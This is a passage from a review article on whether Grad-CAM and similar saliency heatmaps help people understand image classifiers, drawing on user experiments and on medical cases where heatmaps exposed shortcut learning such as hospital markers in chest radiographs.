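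*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a large benefit from heatmaps. Three radiologists read 912 images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But the heatmaps always came second, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same scans again. A heatmap also shows the location of a possible tumour, which is helpful even if it explains nothing about the classifier. Showing the heatmaps first for half of the scans, and adding a group that saw only the classifier's answer, would have separated these effects.

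*Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* told radiologists to be wary of a prediction if the heatmap focused beyond the tumour's edge or was mostly blue. The rule was based on misclassified cases, whose heatmaps had captured the tumour's key features poorly. One senior radiologist's accuracy was 90.2% without the system and 90.8% with it. The study compared using the whole system with having no AI help, so it can't show whether the rule itself helped.

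Experiments that separate the heatmap from the classifier's advice are less encouraging. According to Müller, adding heatmaps usually didn't help experts classify medical images. In one of these experiments, heatmaps alone didn't raise diagnostic accuracy, but the combination of heatmaps, predictions and confidence scores did.

The reader's experience also matters, though not always in the same way. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. It also cites an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the individual image than with explanations based on typical examples. That result goes against the pattern in the review by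 Ud Din and colleagues. In an experiment on bone fractures that Müller reviews, the more experienced radiologists did better with detailed heatmaps than with coarse ones, perhaps because a 7-by-7 grid gives an expert no new information.

### The original Grad-CAM experiments

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two experiments with crowd workers. For the first, they chose photographs containing objects of exactly two classes and made a visualization explaining one of them. They asked 43 workers which of the two classes the visualization showed, and collected nine answers for each visualization. Workers chose the right class in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and in 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone.

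Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation picture by the Grad-CAM heatmap, so the difference of almost 17 points comes from the heatmap. Even with Guided Grad-CAM, workers were wrong in nearly two cases out of five, compared with about half if they had guessed between two classes.

In the second experiment, 54 workers compared the reliability of VGG-16 and AlexNet. VGG-16 was the more accurate network, and the workers saw only images that both networks had classified correctly. The scale ran from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to 2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable). The mean rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

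Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that their explanations help people to trust the better network. But workers already showed most of the preference for VGG-16 when they saw guided backpropagation, whose pictures hardly change when random numbers replace a network's weights. Workers may have preferred whichever network produced the clearer picture. The experiment can't rule this out because it used only one pair of networks. Ruling it out would require a pair in which the less accurate network produces the clearer pictures.

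Because both experiments tested the combined method, they say little about the plain Grad-CAM heatmap that most people use.

### Learning to predict the classifier

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG-16 network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants first studied 12 similar examples with the network's results, and half also saw heatmaps of those examples. The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), not a CAM method. LRP traces the output back through the network to the pixels.

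Participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the network's results correctly, and those without predicted 55.1% (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one photograph out of 14. The network detected the animal, rightly or wrongly, in ten of the photographs, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. Participants couldn't have known this, but their lower scores suggest that neither group understood the network well. They expected it to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right only 42.9% of the time.

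The heatmaps had a much clearer effect on what people noticed. With heatmaps, 83.9% of the features that participants thought the network used were parts of the animal, such as legs and ears, compared with 54.6% without heatmaps. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that this could distract people from properties that a heatmap can't highlight, such as the contrast or lighting of the whole image.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six methods, including Grad-CAM and patch occlusion, on 1,150 crowd workers. Each participant went through three rounds. In each round they studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. They saw heatmaps only while studying, so a heatmap couldn't give away the answer during the test. The usefulness of a method is the accuracy of the people trained with it, divided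 by the accuracy of those trained without heatmaps:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with heatmaps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without heatmaps})}$$

A value above 1 means the heatmaps helped. There were three tasks, each with its own classifier. The first classifier separated huskies from wolves using the background, such as snow or grass. The second separated two families of leaves that laypeople can't easily tell apart. The third was a standard ResNet-50 that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so participants couldn't succeed by naming the animal themselves. The table combines the three rounds, and an asterisk marks a significant improvement over training without heatmaps.

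| Heatmaps seen in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Patch occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Pixel gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Highlights that ignore the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM did best when the classifier used the background. After the first five images, people who had seen its heatmaps correctly predicted 77.6% of the classifier's answers, compared with 55.7% for those who hadn't. Highlights made without using the classifier didn't help, so extra attention can't explain the improvement. This is the best evidence among these experiments that people can learn something true about a classifier from a CAM-type heatmap.

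No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show people where to look but not what the classifier detects there. Snow behind a wolf is obvious once a heatmap highlights it, but a highlight on a fox's ears doesn't reveal whether the classifier responds to their size, shape or colour. In support, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Much of that pattern comes from differences between just three tasks, which also differ in other ways. The explanation does fit Müller's finding that benefits were most consistent in experiments where people had to detect a bias or a bug.

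### Catching the classifier's errors

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 laypeople images with a ResNet-34's answer and confidence, and asked whether each answer was right. One group saw nothing else. The other groups also saw either a Grad-CAM heatmap, a heatmap from extremal perturbation (which searches for the small region that best supports the answer), a heatmap of prominent objects that ignored the classifier, or the three most similar training images of the predicted class. The classifier had labelled a third of the images correctly and made ordinary errors on another third. The rest were adversarial images, altered almost invisibly to cause an error. The table shows how often people judged the answer correctly.

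| Shown besides the answer and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Prominent objects, ignoring the classifier | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference on either set. Since two thirds of the answers were wrong, someone who rejected every answer would have scored about 67%, which is better than any group did on the dog set.

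Results were better for ordinary ImageNet photographs, once Nguyen and colleagues had weighted them to match how often easy and hard cases occur. The classifier alone, accepting its own answer whenever its confidence passed a threshold, was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw only its answer and confidence reached 84.79%, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.77%. But people shown heatmaps that did not depend on the classifier also beat the classifier alone by at least about 6 points, so much of the gain may come from pointing out the main object. Most laypeople know too little about dog breeds to correct the classifier, and on ordinary photographs of dogs, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone, which was right 81.14% of the time.

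Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine learning researchers on ImageNet. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.00% accuracy, and the six who used similar training images averaged 76.67%. The groups were very small, but the results don't suggest that expertise in machine learning made the heatmaps more useful.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed participants four Grad-CAM heatmaps of the same image, each for a different class, and asked which was for the correct class. They left out the class names so that participants couldn't answer from their own knowledge, and compared the results with chance (25%). Participants also guessed which of the four classes the classifier had chosen. A separate group saw one prediction with its heatmap and decided whether to believe the prediction. Each study had 50 participants.

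| Participants who | Birds, classifier right | Birds, classifier wrong | ImageNet, classifier right | ImageNet, classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the correct class from four | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Picked the classifier's choice from four | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| Believed a single prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |

When the classifier had misidentified a bird, people could still pick out the class it had chosen about half of the time, but they picked out the correct class no more often than by guessing. They could evidently learn something from the heatmaps about which class the classifier preferred, but little about whether it was right.

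*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises *HIVE* for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which gives unreliable answers. That criticism is about explanations built from example patches, and it applies less when people choose among four heatmaps.

### Trust in wrong predictions

Participants in *HIVE* believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for reasons to agree with what one has been told. The result shows that heatmaps did not prevent misplaced trust, but it doesn't show that they caused it, because no group judged the same predictions without heatmaps.

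Experiments have found that heatmaps can make people rely too much on a classifier. Nguyen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers on the adversarial dog images when they saw a heatmap or similar training images than when they saw only the classifier's confidence. Müller describes an experiment by Sayres and colleagues in which heatmaps helped doctors recognise a disease that was present, but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients. In another experiment, by Cau and colleagues, heatmaps made people agree more often with predictions the classifier was unsure of and less often with those it was confident in.

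Heatmaps can also reduce undeserved trust. In two experiments that Müller reviews, people who saw heatmaps were less likely to recommend a biased classifier for sale and more likely to recommend one that worked normally, though they didn't reject the biased one completely. Whether heatmaps have this effect probably depends on whether they make the error visible. A heatmap that highlights snow instead of a wolf looks wrong, but one that highlights a dog looks reasonable even if the classifier has named the wrong breed, and people may take it as confirmation that the classifier is right.

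In several experiments, deliberately distorting heatmaps to highlight irrelevant areas had little effect on people's performance. For example, laypeople estimating the age of faces were about as accurate with distorted heatmaps as with normal ones. Some people apparently pay little attention to which areas a heatmap highlights.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations of AI advice misled laypeople more easily than experienced doctors. These explanations included text written by language models, so the result may not carry over to heatmaps. The same paper concludes from clinical research that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

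People's reports of their own trust are a poor guide to how they use AI advice. Gaube and colleagues found in 2021 that clinicians may say they are sceptical of AI advice and follow it anyway. In *HIVE*, participants valued explanations more for high-risk uses, where being misled would do more harm. They said they would give up explanations only for a classifier that was more accurate, by an average of 10.9% for high-risk uses and 6.2% for low-risk ones.

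### Do automatic scores predict usefulness?

Automatic localization scores are quicker to obtain than experimental results, but they barely predict which heatmaps help people. Nguyen and colleagues compared how well each Grad-CAM heatmap overlapped the object with how often people judged that image correctly. The correlation was 0.22 on ImageNet and negligible on the dog images. Pointing-game scores were no better at predicting this. Kim, Meister and colleagues also found almost no relation between localization and people's confidence in a prediction.

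Nguyen and colleagues analyzed only images that the classifier had classified correctly, because the annotated boxes mark the true class. Their analysis therefore can't show whether localization helps people catch errors, when a heatmap that highlights an odd place would be most informative.

Deletion scores were also poor predictors of how useful heatmaps were to people in the experiments by Colin and colleagues. In the husky and leaf tasks, the least useful methods were among those that scored best on deletion. Overall, the relation between deletion performance and usefulness was weak or slightly negative. Each task compared only six methods, which is too few to conclude that faithfulness makes heatmaps less useful.

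A simpler reason to expect a gap is that the deletion score depends on the exact order of thousands of pixels, while a person sees a few coloured areas. A heatmap of scattered dots can rank the pixels well and still be unreadable. Colin and colleagues measured the complexity of heatmaps by how far JPEG could compress them, and for the huskies the simplest heatmaps were the most useful. This favours coarse methods like Grad-CAM when the evidence is a large patch of snow. For the leaves, where the evidence is in veins and edges, the pixel gradients were slightly more useful.

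Experiments with people are rare, but they can also be inexpensive. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50, and Kim, Meister and colleagues paid $70 for their 50-person test of Grad-CAM. Crowd workers can't stand in for radiologists, but a developer can afford to test whether heatmaps will reveal a shortcut to non-specialists.

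## Reports of what heatmaps have revealed in use

Researchers have published many cases in which a heatmap exposed a flaw that accuracy figures had not revealed. Unlike in the experiments with planted evidence, nobody knew in advance what these classifiers used. The cases prove that heatmaps can lead to discoveries, but not how often they do, because people rarely write up a normal-looking heatmap from a flawed classifier. A case is stronger if someone also tested the suspicion without relying on the heatmap.

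### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from a popular image search engine. The network did well on validation images from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on test images. Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted people's faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network relied on gender. It had labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

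A rule that labelled every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right for 85.5% of those search results, so a network could do well on similar images without recognising any stethoscopes. The same rule would be right only half the time on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each job, so a network that reached 82% on such a set must have used other evidence as well.

The researchers added images of male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the number of images per class the same and retrained the network. Accuracy on a balanced test set rose to 90%. In the printed examples, the new heatmaps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and a nurse's short sleeves. Both networks classified that nurse correctly, but the first network's heatmap highlighted her face, which shows that a heatmap can give reason to suspect a network even when its answer is right.

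The pattern of errors and the gain from retraining are good evidence that the first network relied on gender. They don't confirm that it detected gender from faces and hair, since rebalancing the data would also help if the cue were clothing or build. Covering the faces would have tested that. Counting the errors by gender would have exposed the bias without a heatmap, but someone would have had to think of gender first, and in this case the idea came from looking at the heatmaps.

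### Pneumonia and the hospital's own marks

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained on images from the first two sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

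Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. The network's AUC was much lower within each hospital (0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH) than on the combined set, as one would expect if it partly recognised the hospital.

To test this, Zech and colleagues trained networks on five sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

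| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's hospital of origin predicted the disease, the better the networks did on images from the hospitals they were trained on. All four networks trained on unbalanced data did worse on the Indiana images than the network trained on balanced data. These results are strong confirmation, and they don't depend on heatmaps.

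After the cross-hospital tests of the pneumonia network, Zech and colleagues made heatmaps for a different network, which they had trained to identify the hospital each radiograph came from. That network was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. CAM-type heatmaps highlighted the corners of the radiographs, especially a metal token that technicians place there to mark left or right. The heatmaps show how a network can recognise a hospital, but not which image features the pneumonia network used.

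The heatmaps also make the token look more decisive than it was. On average, 36 of the 49 cells each identified NIH with at least 95% probability, so the researchers had to subtract the other hospitals' scores and the image's average before the token stood out. Zech and colleagues conclude that most parts of a radiograph contain traces of its origin. The token may have influenced some of those cells too, because a cell's value can depend on distant pixels, but covering it would probably not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital.

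Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient radiographs from its emergency radiographs without error. Zech and colleagues learned why only by looking through the images themselves. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed.

### COVID-19 scans

Early in the pandemic, many researchers built COVID-19 classifiers from collections in which sick and healthy patients came from different hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Chest X-Ray Images* describes a network trained on one of the larger collections, with more than 70,000 radiographs. The network's balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, was 94%. But its Grad-CAM heatmaps often highlighted the corners of the image or the area around the diaphragm. The paper suggests that the corner highlights came from text stamped there.

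Two further networks were trained to test the suspicion. Balanced accuracy fell to 81% for a network given images cropped to the area of the lungs, and to 87% for one given images with everything but the lungs blacked out. The drops suggest that the surroundings had helped. But losing the surroundings can't fully explain the drops, because the lungs-only images contain less than the cropped ones and still gave higher accuracy.

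Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, also became suspicious when heatmaps from a pneumonia classifier highlighted areas without lung tissue. They propose measuring how much of the hottest area lies outside the lungs, then erasing the lungs step by step. If the data are sound, the classifier should do no better than chance once the lungs are gone. *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening* reports a similar test on several networks, all of which still identified COVID-19 patients with high accuracy after the lungs were removed from the images.

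Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bias Detection in COVID CT-Scan Classifiers*, applied Grad-CAM and RISE to the same networks. Their 746 CT images came from published papers, and some of the COVID-19 images carried letters or coloured marks. For a VGG-16 network, both methods highlighted a red letter "D" in one scan. In scans without coloured marks, the heatmaps typically highlighted the table under the patient. The study did not test whether covering the letter changed the classification, so the network's reliance on it remains a well-founded suspicion.

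The same study compared two DenseNets with validation accuracies of 89.8% and 90.7%. For the scan with the red "D", the first network's heatmaps highlighted the letter and the second's highlighted the lungs. Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues infer that a small gain in accuracy can accompany a drastic change in what a network has learned. But the gain was only one of 118 validation images, and both networks scored 80.3% on the test set. A safer reading is that the heatmaps revealed a difference between two networks whose accuracies were indistinguishable.

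### Reading a wrong answer

Researchers can investigate a misclassification by making heatmaps for both the wrong class and the right one. Petsiuk and colleagues did this with RISE for a photograph of several sheep in which a ResNet-50 also detected a cow. The heatmaps placed the evidence for "sheep" on the white sheep and the evidence for "cow" on the one black sheep. In a photograph of two birds, the network gave "person" a probability of 39%, and most of the evidence for that class lay on the left bird.

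The sheep heatmaps make it less likely that the background led the network to predict a cow, but they don't show which feature of the black sheep misled it. Petsiuk and colleagues raise the possibility that the training data contained too few black sheep. The sheep's shape or posture could also be responsible. Lightening its wool in an image editor and running the network again would distinguish between these explanations.

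Heatmaps of errors can also be too persuasive. Selvaraju and colleagues examined VGG-16's mistakes with Guided Grad-CAM and concluded that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". Some of the mistakes did come from ambiguous labels in ImageNet. But a person can usually find something in a highlighted region that resembles the wrong class, whether or not the network responded to it.

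A blank heatmap does little to explain why a network missed a cancer. *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (2025) found no relevant activation in the Grad-CAM heatmaps of cancers that a network had confidently called normal, and says that this "blindness" explains the failure. If the heatmaps were for the "malignant" class, they mostly restate that the network found little evidence of cancer. The paper acknowledges that Grad-CAM shows where a network focuses but not why it makes its decisions.

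A reader can't infer from a convincing heatmap that the model gave the class a high probability. In the altered photograph that VGG-16 classified as an airliner, the probability of "tiger cat" fell to about $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$, yet the "tiger cat" heatmap still located the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues called this robustness.

The heatmap for "tiger cat" is robust as a way of finding cats but misleading as an explanation of the classifier's answer. The probabilities imply that the score for "airliner" was about 37 points above the score for "tiger cat". Raising the "airliner" score alone could produce that gap while leaving the cat's score and heatmap unchanged. If the attack also lowered the cat's score, rescaling the heatmap would hide the drop. A heatmap therefore doesn't show how strongly the classifier supports a class, and explaining why it answered "airliner" requires the heatmap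 for "airliner".

### What location leaves out

A highlighted face could mean that a network uses hair length, make-up, age or skin colour. A heatmap shows location, so it can't separate cues that occupy the same pixels, and this problem is worst when a shortcut lies on the object. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, which doctors treat with a tube in the chest, so many radiographs labelled "pneumothorax" also show a tube. A heatmap from a classifier that detects tubes would highlight the chest and look reasonable, but the classifier could miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Testing it separately on radiographs without tubes would reveal this failure.

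Other shortcuts have no specific location in the image. Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, trained networks on COVIDx, a popular collection whose COVID-19 and other images came from different sources. Instead of CAM or RISE, they used XRAI, a gradient method that scores whole regions. Its heatmaps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including places where text can appear. The obvious remedy was to black out everything except the lungs and retrain.

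The table shows precision, the share of positive answers that were correct. Half the images in each test set were positive, so guessing would give about 0.50. The other collection came from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

| Network | Whole image, COVIDx | Whole image, other collection | Lungs only, COVIDx | Lungs only, other collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
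| ResNet50 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

With the surroundings blacked out, the networks still did almost perfectly on COVIDx and not much better than guessing on the other collection. Dhont and colleagues conclude that the shortcut was a difference in overall pixel values, such as contrast or noise, rather than the text. The outline of the lungs also remained visible and may have contributed. Someone who trusted the heatmaps would have removed the text and wrongly believed the problem was solved.

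A test with the image sources swapped confirmed that the networks had learned to recognize where the images came from. Networks trained with COVID-19 images from COVIDx and negative images from Valencia found only 4% to 8% of the COVID-19 cases when the test set had COVID-19 images from Valencia and negative images from COVIDx.

Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, object that most searches for shortcuts still involve examining one heatmap at a time and depend on people being able to see the shortcut. Their alternative, OSCAR, finds the regions linked to a sensitive patient attribute by automatically comparing how heatmaps rank parts of the image. This should make the search less dependent on a few chosen examples, but a difference in contrast across the whole image could still be hard to localise.

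### Heatmaps as reassurance

Developers also present heatmaps as evidence that a classifier works properly. *CovidAID* (2020) used RISE with 1,000 masks per radiograph as an additional check to rule out overfitting in a COVID-19 classifier. This check isn't enough, because the results of Dhont and colleagues show that a network restricted to the lungs can still depend on the source of the image.

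*AdvBlur* (2025) tested a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, by hiding the regions that Grad-CAM highlighted. Average accuracy on three datasets fell from 68.46% to 58.79%, with drops ranging from 17 points on one dataset to 4 on another. The paper takes the drop as evidence that the network relies on clinically relevant features. However, it reports no comparison with hiding equally large regions elsewhere, which the wafer-inspection audit showed to be important. Even with that comparison, the test would show only that the regions affect the classifier's answer, not that they contain features a doctor would use.

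In November 2026, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested the reassurance directly in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on NIH radiographs, then tested both on radiographs from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions about findings. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were wrong, so there were many errors to catch.

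For each decision, the researchers divided the share of the heat that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If the chest fills 60% of the image and receives 90% of the heat, the result is 1.5. Evenly spread heat gives 1. For the DenseNet's Grad-CAM heatmaps, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for correct and wrong findings alike, so most wrong findings came with a heatmap in a plausible place. Fewer than 3% of the DenseNet's reported findings scored below 1.

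The researchers then measured how often a correct finding had a higher value than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance. At NIH the figure was 48% for the DenseNet's heatmaps and 65% for its confidence. In Hanoi it was 62% and 69%. Adding the heatmap value to an error detector based on confidence never improved the detector by more than about one percentage point. It made the detector worse in Hanoi because the researchers had fitted the detector on NIH data, where heat concentrated on the chest was associated with slightly more errors, whereas in Hanoi it was associated with fewer.

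Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm also needs strong evidence, which usually lies in the chest too. Their measure is crude, since heat on the wrong lung counts as much as heat on the correct one, and they didn't test what radiologists would notice. Still, case reports can't replace this kind of study, because it counts the wrong answers whose heatmaps looked fine.

### Professional advice and official rules

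Chapagai and colleagues advise hospitals to monitor a classifier by its confidence and to readjust its decision thresholds on local patients. With thresholds from NIH, the DenseNet detected 42% of oedema cases at NIH but under 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford patients well. Keeping only the more confident half of the reported findings lowered the share that were false by 6 to 14 percentage points at every site.

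For pathology, Innani and colleagues published recommendations in August 2026 that leave heatmaps a larger role. They consider heatmaps useful for exploring and debugging a classifier but insufficient for clinical use or regulatory approval, because a heatmap can't distinguish a real cause from a coincidence. They recommend these checks:

- Report at least one gradient-based method, such as Grad-CAM, together with one that alters the image, such as RISE, and describe where they disagree.
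- Alter the highlighted region and measure whether the prediction changes. Blurring, filling from neighbouring tissue or varying the stain colour is more realistic than blanking the region out.
- Check whether the classifier responds to features that pathologists recognise, such as the structure of glands.
- Repeat the explanations on images from other institutions, scanners and staining procedures.

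When two methods highlight the same region, as Grad-CAM and RISE did with the red "D", they give better evidence about location than one heatmap does. Agreement doesn't help when the cue is contrast, texture or a tube inside the chest, so other checks matter too. Innani and colleagues found few pathology studies that combined tests of influence, medical meaning and consistency between sites.

Regulators have approved AI tools that detect cancer in tissue, such as Paige Prostate and Ibex Galen. But according to Innani and colleagues, neither the US Food and Drug Administration's framework nor Europe's CE marking specifies what evidence of explainability is sufficient. They propose stricter requirements for riskier tools. A heatmap might be enough for a tool that only sorts slides for review, while high-risk tools would need several explanation methods and tests at several sites.

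A panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology classed explainability as recommended but not mandatory for AI-based biomarkers, while it considered reliable reference labels, performance and generalization to new patients essential.
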